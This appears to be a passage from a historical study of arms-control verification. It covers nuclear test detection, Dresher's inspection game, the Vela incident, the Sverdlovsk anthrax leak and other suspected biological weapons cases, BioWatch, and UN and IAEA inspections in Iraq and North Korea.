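The Soviet Union soon provided a partial test of Ikle's argument. It ended its moratorium at the end of August 1961 and on 1 September began its largest series of nuclear tests yet, which it had evidently been preparing for some time. Moscow announced what it was doing, so detection was not an issue. Scoville had predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught in a secret test.

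A United Nations resolution urged the Soviet Union not to explode a planned bomb of 50 megatons or more (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons), but on 30 October 1961 it exploded one of about 58 megatons. The American military response was slow. During the moratorium, officials had not even let the weapons laboratories buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to resume testing. The laboratories managed a small underground test on 15 September, but the United States did not resume atmospheric testing until 26 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. Politics added to the delay, since Kennedy at first held back and several allies asked him not to resume.

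A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found that the Soviet tests had brought sizeable gains, including more powerful and relatively lighter weapons. It also concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. This supports Ikle's view that a state needs a response ready in advance, though it does not prove that better US preparation would have deterred the tests. The moratorium also consisted only of parallel promises, and no treaty banned preparations.

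In March 1962 the United States proposed measures to give earlier warning of test preparations. Heads of state would periodically declare that they were not preparing to test, and each side could inspect the other's declared test sites a set number of times a year. The Soviet Union rejected the wider proposal, which also included inspections of suspicious tremors. The United States could still prepare its own response without Soviet consent, and it made this preparation a condition of the 1963 treaty.

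General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the military's support depended on four safeguards:

- **Underground testing.** The United States had to continue an extensive programme of permitted tests to improve its weapons.
- **Laboratories.** It had to maintain modern weapons laboratories and research programmes.
- **Atmospheric testing.** It had to keep the facilities and resources to resume banned tests promptly if the treaty failed.
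- **Monitoring.** It had to improve its ability to detect violations and follow other countries' nuclear work.

These commitments cost money every year, whether or not anyone cheated, but they meant that a future president would not have to reassemble test crews and equipment after a Soviet breach. They also made preparations less likely to be misread. During the moratorium, the laboratories had not bought cable because the purchase could have looked like a secret decision to resume testing. After 1963, the preparations were part of a public bargain, so Soviet leaders could see them without concluding that an American test was imminent.

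The safeguards also limited what the treaty could achieve, because the underground testing that kept the weapons laboratories practised let them continue developing new weapons. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

### Dresher's inspection game

An inspector with a fixed quota also has to decide when to use it. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analysed this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), with seismic events under a test ban as one of his examples. In a simple version of the game, an inspector has $m$ inspections to use over $n$ periods. The other side can violate the agreement at most once, in any period, and learns after each period whether the inspector has used an inspection. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there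 is none, and the other side gets the opposite score.

The value of the game is the inspector's average score when both sides play as well as possible:

$$V(n,m) = -\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ periods out of $n$. A value of 0 means the violator gains nothing by cheating, and a value of −1 means the violator can cheat freely.

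The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability $q$. If the other side cheats in that period, the inspector's average score is $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$. If the other side waits, then with probability $q$ the inspector has already used the inspection, so the other side can cheat safely in the second period and the inspector scores −1. Otherwise the inspector will inspect in the second period, so the other side does not cheat and the score is 0. Waiting therefore gives the inspector an average score of $-q$.

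The inspector does best by making the two choices equally attractive to the violator. Setting $2q - 1 = -q$ gives $q = 1/3$ and a value of −1/3. The formula gives the same value, since $\binom{1}{1}$ is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 2 = 3. The inspector should hold the inspection back two times out of three, because an unused inspection still deters violations.

A planner can solve longer games in the same way, one period at a time, using $V = (a+b)/(2+b-a)$, where $a$ is the value of the remaining game after an inspection and $b$ is its value after a period without one. With ten periods, two inspections give a value of −36/56, or about −0.64, and five give −126/638, or about −0.20. Inspecting half the periods therefore gets the inspector most of the way to full deterrence, provided that the violator cannot predict which periods will be inspected.

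The same formula suggests, roughly, that the gap between the two sides in the talks was significant. If each suspicious tremor counts as a period and there are 12 a year, the three visits Khrushchev would accept have a value of about −0.55, compared with about −0.04 for the eight at the bottom of Kennedy's range.

But the game assumes that the violator loses no more by being caught than he gains by succeeding, which leaves out Ikle's point. Suppose he instead loses ten times as much. In the game with two periods and one inspection, the inspector can then hold the violator's average gain to 1/12 instead of 1/3. A government that cannot get a larger inspection quota may therefore improve deterrence by making its response stronger or more certain.

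Inspectors in this game never make false accusations. *Inspection games in arms control*, a survey of later work, describes how theorists had to add statistical decision theory when they turned to nuclear material accounting, where measurement errors are unavoidable. Test-ban inspectors would have made mistakes too. If they mistook an earthquake site for a test site on 2% of visits, 20 visits a year would produce a false accusation about every two and a half years, and three visits a year would produce one about every 17 years. A government that expects to be falsely accused has less reason to comply with the ban.

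Several of the game's other assumptions also fail between states. The number of earthquakes is not fixed in advance, and a violator may test more than once. The two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, since both may lose if a false accusation destroys a useful treaty. The most important of these assumptions is that the other side will always cheat whenever it would benefit. Scoville left Geneva believing that the Soviet Union was not planning a secret test, partly because its delegates had pressed for a more sensitive network than the West first wanted. If he was right, three visits might have been enough, but an American planner who could not be sure of Soviet intentions had reason to ask for more.

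### The double flash of 1979

The United States used satellites called Vela to watch for tests banned by the 1963 treaty. Their optical sensors recorded flashes on the Earth below. A nuclear explosion in the air produces two pulses of light because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. On 22 September 1979, two sensors on Vela 6911 recorded a double flash that appeared to come from the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean.

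*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) explains that the satellite's two sensors did not agree as well as they should have, because the relative strength of their signals was odd during the second pulse. The White House asked a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess the event. In mid-1980 the panel judged that the signals were more likely to be sunlight reflected from debris, thrown off when a small meteoroid hit the satellite, than a nuclear explosion. Debris that close could look different to each sensor, while a distant explosion should look much the same to both. Radioactive debris had confirmed the Soviet test in 1949, but the search for it this time had not produced an accepted trace of a test.

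Other government experts thought that the flash was a bomb. A CIA-sponsored panel of scientists had reported in October 1979 that a nuclear test was likely (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). American intelligence agencies also concluded in a joint memorandum that it was a nuclear explosion, according to the catalogue entry for the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *US Interagency Intelligence Memorandum, 'The 22 September 1979 Event'* (1979). The National Security Archive (2006) released further studies showing that many officials and scientists disagreed with the Ruina panel, including analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory.

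Secret atmospheric tests and meteoroid strikes that looked like nuclear explosions were both rare. The probability that the signal came from a test depended on which was rarer, and nobody had good figures for either. Wright and De Geer later re-examined the signal using newer research on space dust and high-speed impacts, and found it consistent with a nuclear explosion. *The Vela Incident*, an article on Space.com, notes that the 1980 panel had not offered a model for its meteoroid theory and that the case remains unresolved. "Consistent with" is a fairly weak finding, but the reassessment makes the panel's preferred explanation look less persuasive.

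The uncertainty was politically convenient. The leading suspicion was that Israel had conducted a test, perhaps with South African help, and President Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt that March. A firm finding would have put him under pressure either to accuse a close partner or to ignore an apparent breach of the 1963 treaty. The treaty had no procedure for investigating a suspected test. The American safeguards prepared the country to resume its own testing, which would have been a poor response to a single small explosion by another state.

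One senior intelligence official called the White House study a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations", according to a National Security Archive summary reprinted by History News Network. That is one participant's opinion, and the mismatch between the sensors was a real reason for doubt. But even an honest panel could not have made up for the lack of a response. A test was likely enough to justify questioning the suspected governments privately and monitoring the southern oceans more closely, whether or not the panel settled what the satellite had seen.

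## 1979 to the present: Suspected biological weapons

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. American officials suspected that the bacteria had escaped from a military laboratory. Nobody disputed the deaths, but infected meat could also have caused them, because livestock catch anthrax naturally.

Suspicions about biological weapons are unusually hard to settle. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but allows work on them for medicine and defence. Vaccine and weapons factories grow microbes in the same kinds of vessel. According to National Defense University's *Are We Prepared?* (2009), whether a country with a modern pharmaceutical industry can possess biological weapons depends far more on intent than on capability. The IAEA's accounting methods would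 not help much, because a few cells from a freezer can grow into a large stock within days of a correct inventory.

The convention also has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has inherited the Soviet Union's veto. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

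### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988, two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak presented this account at meetings in the United States. They described 96 cases, of which 79 were intestinal and 17 affected the skin, and said all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917, which gave the account some support. Four American scientists at the meetings, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought it plausible but wanted more evidence.

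They got it only after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes two visits to the city, in 1992 and 1993. Local medical officials told the team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so it had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources, including a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, names on graves, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and bereaved families. The pathologists had already published evidence that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

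The team then worked out where each patient had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients it could place, 57 had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the southern edge of the city. Beyond the city, livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Five reservists who fell ill lived and worked outside the strip, but had attended daytime classes at an army base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Their cases helped to establish the date. The city airport's records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of April. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after that Monday.

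The wind was the strongest evidence. Both explanations accounted for sick people and animals, but infected meat did not explain why the cases followed the wind direction. Western analysts could have obtained the weather data from an archive in Colorado, but they did not know where the patients had been, and they could find out only by going to the city and asking.

The study proved that the bacteria had escaped from Compound 19, but not what the facility had been doing with them. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the convention allows. The team's estimates of the release ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, so its size did not show whether the work was for vaccines or weapons. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, was quoted in 1992 as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. The head of his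 disarmament committee then expressed doubt. According to a later account in Infection Control Today, which draws partly on the testimony of the former Soviet scientist Ken Alibek, the cause was a faulty filter at a plant that produced anthrax spores.

### Biopreparat and the trilateral visits

Washington had suspected the military laboratory at Sverdlovsk from early on. Western intelligence failed more seriously over Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was a cover for a weapons programme far larger than Western governments had supposed, and that its work included plague bacteria bred to resist antibiotics.

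Pasechnik, a well-placed source, had revealed more about Biopreparat than a decade of watching buildings had. Satellites could photograph its institutes, but from above they looked like what the Soviet Union said they were. Still, he was a single source, and the British and Americans had to judge whether he was exaggerating his own importance. Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, defected in 1992 and confirmed the main points of Pasechnik's account.

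Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush now faced Ikle's question about what happens after detection. In 1990 they raised the suspected programme privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. A public accusation might have weakened him and endangered other arms agreements. Moscow denied the charge. It let British and American experts visit four sites in January 1991 but restricted what they could see. Yeltsin's government admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention.

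That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a procedure to remove the remaining doubts. Each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites would follow once the three governments agreed on rules. Western teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer.

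The three governments never agreed on the rules for military sites, and the visits lapsed in the mid-1990s. Russia's main military biological laboratories, including Compound 19, stayed closed to visitors. Equal treatment had made the visits politically acceptable to Moscow, but it also let Russia slow them down by answering each demand for access to a Russian laboratory with a matching demand for access to a Western company or army base. The civilian visits covered the part of the programme that Pasechnik and Alibek had already exposed. They could not show whether work continued at the military sites, and American officials still accuse Russia of maintaining an offensive programme.

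### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, publicly accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had said that aircraft released a yellow substance and that people then fell ill and died. The US government later attributed more than 6,000 deaths in Laos to such attacks. The first physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, on which a University of Minnesota laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds.

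The laboratory evidence weakened as scientists did more tests. US Army chemists and Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down examined many more samples and could not confirm the finding. Moulds also produce trichothecenes naturally on crops, and American officials made their accusation before anyone had measured how common the poisons were in the region. Without that measurement, an analyst cannot say how much more likely a leaf is to be contaminated if there was an attack than if there was not.

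Other scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen grains whose protein had been digested. Meselson and the bee biologist Thomas Seeley proposed that the spots were the faeces of giant Asian honeybees, which leave their nests in swarms to defecate and can spatter a wide area with yellow drops. They saw this happen in Thailand in 1984. Chinese scientists had already traced a similar yellow rain in Jiangsu province to bees in 1976.

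Defenders of the charge suggested that the Soviet Union had mixed pollen with the poison to help it lodge in the lungs, but this hardly explains why insects had already digested the pollen. Their better argument is that bees explain the spots but not the deaths. In a 2007 reassessment, the public health researchers Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer concluded that the refugees' testimony and other evidence still pointed to chemical attacks, and many Hmong survivors agree. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation.

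The Hmong certainly suffered military attacks, and some may have involved other kinds of chemicals. But Haig had specifically alleged the use of a toxin, and an American team sent to Thailand in 1983 to look for corroboration found none. The toxin charge was therefore probably a false alarm. A private inquiry with control samples would have cost little and taken a few months. Washington instead accused Moscow first, which committed it to a conclusion that its own laboratories then failed to support. This gave others a reason to doubt its accusation about Sverdlovsk, which was correct.

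### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

Today any UN member state with a suspicion like Haig's can report a possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons to the Secretary-General, who can send investigators without a Security Council vote. The General Assembly set up this Secretary-General's Mechanism in 1987, after UN inquiries into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war. It has no permanent inspectors. Governments nominate experts and laboratories to a roster, and the Secretary-General calls on them when needed.

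The Mechanism's biggest test concerned chemical weapons. In March 2013 the Syrian government asked for an investigation of an alleged attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, and other governments reported further attacks. Syria and the UN argued for months over which sites the team could visit, and the team did not reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of the city. Within a week, inspectors were collecting soil, rocket parts and blood samples there, and on 16 September they reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin.

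This speed was largely luck, because the inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate older complaints. Most of them came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has permanent staff and tested laboratories. No such body exists for biological weapons, so a team investigating them would depend much more on the roster. The inspectors in Syria also had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets.

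The Mechanism covers only alleged use. A government that suspected another country of running a secret programme like Biopreparat could not invoke it until a weapon had allegedly been used, and investigators would still need the host country's permission to enter.

### The American smallpox plan

A government that cannot find out whether an enemy has a biological weapon can still prepare for its effects. The United States began preparing for a smallpox attack in this way in December 2002, when President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and health workers. Vaccination had eradicated the disease by 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially kept the virus. But Alibek had described Soviet production of smallpox as a weapon, and American analysts suspected that Iraq and North Korea held secret samples. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies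 judged the chances about even that Iraq's biological weapons programme included smallpox.

The first civilian stage was meant to cover about 500,000 health workers, who would treat the first patients and vaccinate everybody else. Up to ten million more health and emergency workers would follow. By the end of 2003 only about 40,000 civilians had received the vaccine, or 8% of the first target.

Many hospitals and nurses had refused to take part from the start. The vaccine contains a live virus related to smallpox, which can spread to a patient with a weak immune system, and at first nobody had arranged to compensate people it harmed. Officials were also asking workers to accept a known risk because of intelligence the workers could not see. In March 2003, doctors reported heart problems the planners had not expected. They eventually counted 21 civilian cases of suspected inflammation of the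 heart or its lining. At least two vaccinated workers died of heart attacks, although investigators did not establish that the vaccine had caused them.

These few cases mattered because they could raise the action threshold. Older experience suggested about one death per million vaccinations, or about 0.5 deaths if 500,000 people were vaccinated. If having vaccinated staff in place would save a net 1,000 lives in an attack (an illustrative figure), the plan was worthwhile at any probability of attack above about 0.05%. If the vaccine did cause both heart attack deaths, the same plan would kill about 25 people and the threshold would rise to about 2.5%. An attack was far less likely than the even chance that analysts gave to an Iraqi smallpox programme, because an enemy would need to have the virus, be able to spread it and choose to do so.

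Searchers found no smallpox weapon in Iraq after the invasion of March 2003, which removed much of the remaining urgency. In June the government's vaccine advisers recommended against expanding the programme, and it gradually stopped without a formal end.

Defenders of the US smallpox vaccination programme argued that the disease spreads from person to person, that most young Americans had no immunity, and that a hospital could not easily vaccinate its staff while the first patients were arriving. The armed forces, which screened recruits and could order vaccination, met their target, vaccinating more than 450,000 people by mid-2003. But the vaccine usually protects people who receive it within a few days of exposure. The government had also ordered enough doses for the whole population, and stored doses cause no side effects. With a stockpile, trained vaccinators and a small group of vaccinated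 staff, the government could have had much of the benefit while delaying mass vaccination until a case appeared.

### BioWatch

The other standing preparation was a network of air monitors. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up BioWatch in 2003, after anthrax spores sent through the mail killed five Americans in 2001. According to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), the department installed the first monitors within 80 days of the president's announcement. By 2015 there were about 600 in more than 30 cities, at a cost of nearly $87 million a year.

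Each collector draws air through a filter, much as American weather planes did in 1949. Staff usually collect the filters once a day and take them to a laboratory, which tests them for the DNA of a few dangerous microbes. If a screening test is positive, the laboratory tests for other parts of the same microbe's DNA, and if these tests are positive too, it declares an alert. The process takes 12 to 36 hours from the time the collector catches the microbe.

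From 2003 to 2014 BioWatch produced 149 alerts, none of which came from an attack. Most were due to harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. Scientists had not known how common these relatives were because nobody had had a reason to look for them. DHS officials argued that the alerts were not false positives, since the monitors had detected something real, but detecting a microbe does not establish that there is a threat. Local health officials had to decide whether to treat each alert as an attack, and they chose to disregard every one, sometimes after hours of tense discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015).

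BioWatch's tests rarely produced errors. Six hundred filters a day come to about 219,000 a year, so 12 false alerts a year would mean an error on roughly one filter in 18,000. But attacks are much rarer than false alerts. If one attack a century hit a monitored city and BioWatch had an 80% chance of detecting it, only about one alert in 1,550 would be real at the old rate of false alerts.

The Air Force had 111 false alerts before it detected the Soviet bomb, but its analysts had two weeks to check the debris. Doctors need to treat anthrax before patients become very ill, so BioWatch needed more selective laboratory tests. It adopted a stricter cut-off in 2011 and better tests by the end of 2012, and had no alerts in the following two years. If false alerts fell to one every two years, about one alert in 64 would be real under the same assumptions. That is still a low proportion, but high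 enough to justify urgent checks at hospitals and nearby collectors. GAO notes that a stricter cut-off generally also makes a test less sensitive.

Nobody knows how likely BioWatch is to detect an attack. DHS officials said that it could detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that they had never set the performance requirements needed to support this claim. DHS also could not test the whole system, because that would have meant releasing dangerous germs in a city. GAO advised DHS not to pay for upgrades until it had established what the existing system could do. DHS had already cancelled an automated replacement in 2014, and it later paused another, Biodetection for the 21st Century.

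Sverdlovsk is the best argument for such monitors. Soviet doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April 1979, nine days after the release, by which time at least 14 people had died. A filter in the right place could have given the warning a week earlier, when antibiotics might have saved most of the later victims. But the deadly strip of the city was narrow, and a network with about 20 collectors per city could easily have missed it. Umair Shah ran the health department around Houston, where BioWatch had its first alert in 2003. He defended BioWatch more modestly in Scientific American's *U.S. Bioterror Detection Program Comes Under Scrutiny*, as one of many tools that officials consider together.

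Congress used its 2026 spending law to dissolve the office that ran BioWatch and disperse its work within DHS, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), but the programme continues. Its monitors operated in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offers $35 million for field operations and some laboratory work, and states that the system protects roughly one third of the population. In July 2026, St. Charles County, Missouri, voted to join, partly because the nearest monitors lay downwind of it. In September, DHS officials promised large investments in newer detectors, some of which they were already testing in the New York subway, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026).

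*Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026) gives a less flattering reason for the system's survival. Congress would not pay to improve it, but nobody wanted to be blamed for closing it shortly before an attack it might have detected. More years without an attack would not show whether the monitors could detect one.

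## 1991 to 1999: Inspection powers built after Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been secretly building plants to enrich uranium for a bomb. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the effort employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and might have been worth $5–10 billion. They judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

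Newspapers had speculated about secret work in Iraq for years, but foreign governments had missed its scale. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began in January 1991, and inspectors later found more than 20 sites.

### What the old rules let inspectors see

Under its safeguards agreement, Iraq had to list its nuclear material, and inspectors on routine visits went to agreed points in the listed facilities to check that it was there. At Tuwaitha they saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The inspectors could truthfully report that all the listed material was present without knowing what went on in the other buildings.

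In April 1991, as a condition of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare all its weapons programmes and open any site to inspectors. It told the IAEA to find and eliminate any nuclear weapons work, and set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to do the same for biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq's declaration of 27 April listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out the enrichment plants and the weapons design centre at Al Atheer, according to an IAEA text reposted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

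The first IAEA team arrived in May and found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed that the site had needed a huge supply of electricity and held many identical distribution cabinets. Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the Manhattan Project then studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that separate light from heavy uranium atoms by bending their paths in a magnetic field. Some commentators called the method obsolete because the United States had given it up in the 1940s. Thorne thought it dangerous to dismiss a method for that reason, because modern computers and magnets could have improved it.

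The second team searched for the magnets. Iraqi officials kept the team out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors arrived at another camp without warning. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. The IAEA team concluded that Iraq had an undeclared enrichment programme. On 7 July Iraq admitted to working on three enrichment methods, and it later emerged that Iraq held almost 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

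The inspectors would probably not have found the magnets without the photographs, but the photographs alone would not have convinced sceptical governments. The old system had kept intelligence separate from inspection, because governments gave the IAEA little intelligence and routine inspectors could not have followed it up.

### Monitoring Iraq for the long term

Once inspectors had destroyed the weapons and factories they knew of, they had to make sure that Iraq did not rebuild them. Tucker (1996) describes this as the third phase of the UN effort, after surveying the programmes and destroying them. Monitoring was difficult because much of the remaining equipment had peaceful uses. UNSCOM first made a baseline inspection of each site to record what was there and what it could produce. Its technicians then installed cameras and other sensors and attached tamper-proof tags to important machines.

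The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that by October 1995 UNSCOM had more than 40 cameras at 16 missile sites and 19 air samplers at six chemical plants. Staff in Baghdad could watch pictures from the missile sites as they came in. Biological monitoring covered 79 sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies whose equipment could also grow germs. Resident teams visited without notice, helicopters photographed sites from low altitude, and an American U-2 plane had flown over Iraq 269 times. UNSCOM expected to spend about $20 million in the following year, not counting the staff and aircraft that governments lent it.

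Iraq was allowed to keep missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so UNSCOM tagged them and checked that nobody had extended their range. Three times a year it chose 10% of them for inspection. If the choice was random, a single modified missile had about a 27% chance of being selected within a year. If Iraq had modified ten, the chance of selecting at least one was about 96%.

The system caught some violations. In the summer of 1995, inspectors found that Iraq had moved and used four tagged items of chemical equipment without permission. Cameras also showed a missile factory running machines that UNSCOM had marked for destruction.

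Monitoring of imports was weaker. UNSCOM and the IAEA wanted Iraq and its suppliers to give notice of any sale of sensitive goods, so that inspectors could tag the goods on arrival. The Security Council did not approve this until March 1996. In the meantime, Iraq bought missile equipment through middlemen and front companies, and in November 1995 Jordan intercepted a shipment of missile guidance parts bound for Iraq.

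### What Hussein Kamel's defection showed

On 20 June 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council it was confident of detecting any attempt to rebuild missiles or chemical weapons. According to *United Nations report on disarmament in Iraq*, UNSCOM also thought that the remaining gaps in those two areas did not look like an effort to hide weapons. It had no such confidence about biological weapons. Iraq could not account for large amounts of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and on 1 July it admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

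On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It blamed Kamel for hiding this. On 20 August it directed the inspectors to a farm where a locked chicken house held more than half a million pages of documents. The papers and further questioning showed that Iraq had made the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale, although it had previously admitted only to laboratory work. Iraq also acknowledged building its own missile engines.

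Iraq made its first admissions before the inspectors had spoken to Kamel, whom they met in Amman on 22 August, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*. Iraqi officials evidently expected him to talk and wanted to disclose the information first. Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after inspections began. That claim was much harder to check, because Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret and then lied about the quantities.

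These disclosures show that UNSCOM had designed its monitoring around a false history. Almost all of them concerned work done before the cameras were in place, so they are not evidence that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons while inspectors were watching. UNSCOM's confidence in June had depended on knowing where to point its equipment. UNSCOM had warned in a report to the United Nations (1994) that uncertainty about past programmes would carry over into the monitoring. For example, Iraq had hidden that sites outside its main chemical weapons complex had taken part in the chemical programme, so inspectors had not known to look at them.

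The papers and interviews also revealed that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash programme to make a bomb from uranium that was under safeguards. It planned to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and turn it into metal by April 1991. The IAEA called this a blatant and readily detectable violation, but inspectors who came only twice a year might not have detected it until after the metal was ready.

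Monitoring ended in 1998, when Iraq stopped cooperating in the autumn and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) reports that the UN had installed 30 cameras at seven suspected chemical and biological plants and 23 air samplers at 15 chemical sites, but that no inspections had taken place since the inspectors left. The equipment was of little use without people to maintain it and visit the sites. UN inspectors did not return until late 2002.

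### Four rights of access

UNSCOM's powers came from a resolution imposed on a defeated country, and no government would have accepted them by choice. During the 1990s, governments negotiated or revived weaker inspection rights that applied to many countries.

| Right | Trigger | Notice | Who can block it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA finds a state's information and routine inspections insufficient | No fixed period, but the IAEA must consult the state first | The suspected state, by refusing and accepting the consequences | North Korea refused one in 1993 |
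| Access under the Additional Protocol (1997) | A check for undeclared work at nuclear sites, or a question about another location | 24 hours, or two hours for a building at a site that inspectors are already visiting | Any state, by not joining; a member can also refuse, in breach of its obligations | Well over a hundred visits in a typical year |
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | A request from any member about any place in another member's territory | 12 hours before the team reaches the country, then up to 108 hours before it enters the site | Three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council | No member has requested one |
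| On-site inspection under the test-ban treaty (1996) | A member's request, based on the treaty's sensors or on national technical means | At least 24 hours before the team arrives, which must be within six days of the request | Any 22 of the 51 Executive Council members, by withholding their votes | Unavailable until the treaty enters into force |

The IAEA had been entitled to carry out special inspections since the early 1970s but had hardly considered using them at undeclared sites. In February 1992 its board confirmed that it could inspect such sites. Romania's new government invited a special inspection that year to clear up questions about secret work under the old regime, but the first real test of the power was in North Korea.

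North Korea told the IAEA in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio between the two shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. Samples that inspectors took from the plant pointed to at least three operations between 1989 and 1991, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had.

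The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993, and later that month the board saw the photographs and gave North Korea a month to agree. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council only called on it to reconsider. In 1994 the United States negotiated an agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors, but put off the disputed inspection for years, and the inspection never took place.

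Blix had strong evidence and used the correct procedure, but he did not get access. His demand helped bring about the freeze, which stopped plutonium production at the site until 2002, something an inspection alone could not have done. But other governments could also see that a state could respond to the IAEA's strongest demand by threatening to leave the treaty, and then use that threat to bargain.

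The IAEA designed the Additional Protocol partly to avoid such confrontations. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history, traces it to Iraq, North Korea and South Africa, where the IAEA had to verify the history of a bomb programme that the government had already dismantled. States that join must declare much more, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places and wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. At Tuwaitha, such rules would have let inspectors request access to the other three-quarters of the site at two hours' notice. The rules would have been less useful for finding Tarmiya, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to question a transformer factory.

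More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but North Korea never signed one. A visit under the protocol carries little stigma because inspectors also visit states that nobody suspects.

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention begins when one government accuses another. The United States had proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime" in 1984, but by 1991 it was worried about protecting its own secrets and supported weaker rules. Under the final rules, the inspected state can argue over the boundary of the site, cover sensitive equipment and limit which rooms the team enters. While it waits, the team may watch traffic leaving the site. Up to five days can pass between the first notice and entry, which is enough time to remove small items but probably not to clean every chemical trace from a large plant.

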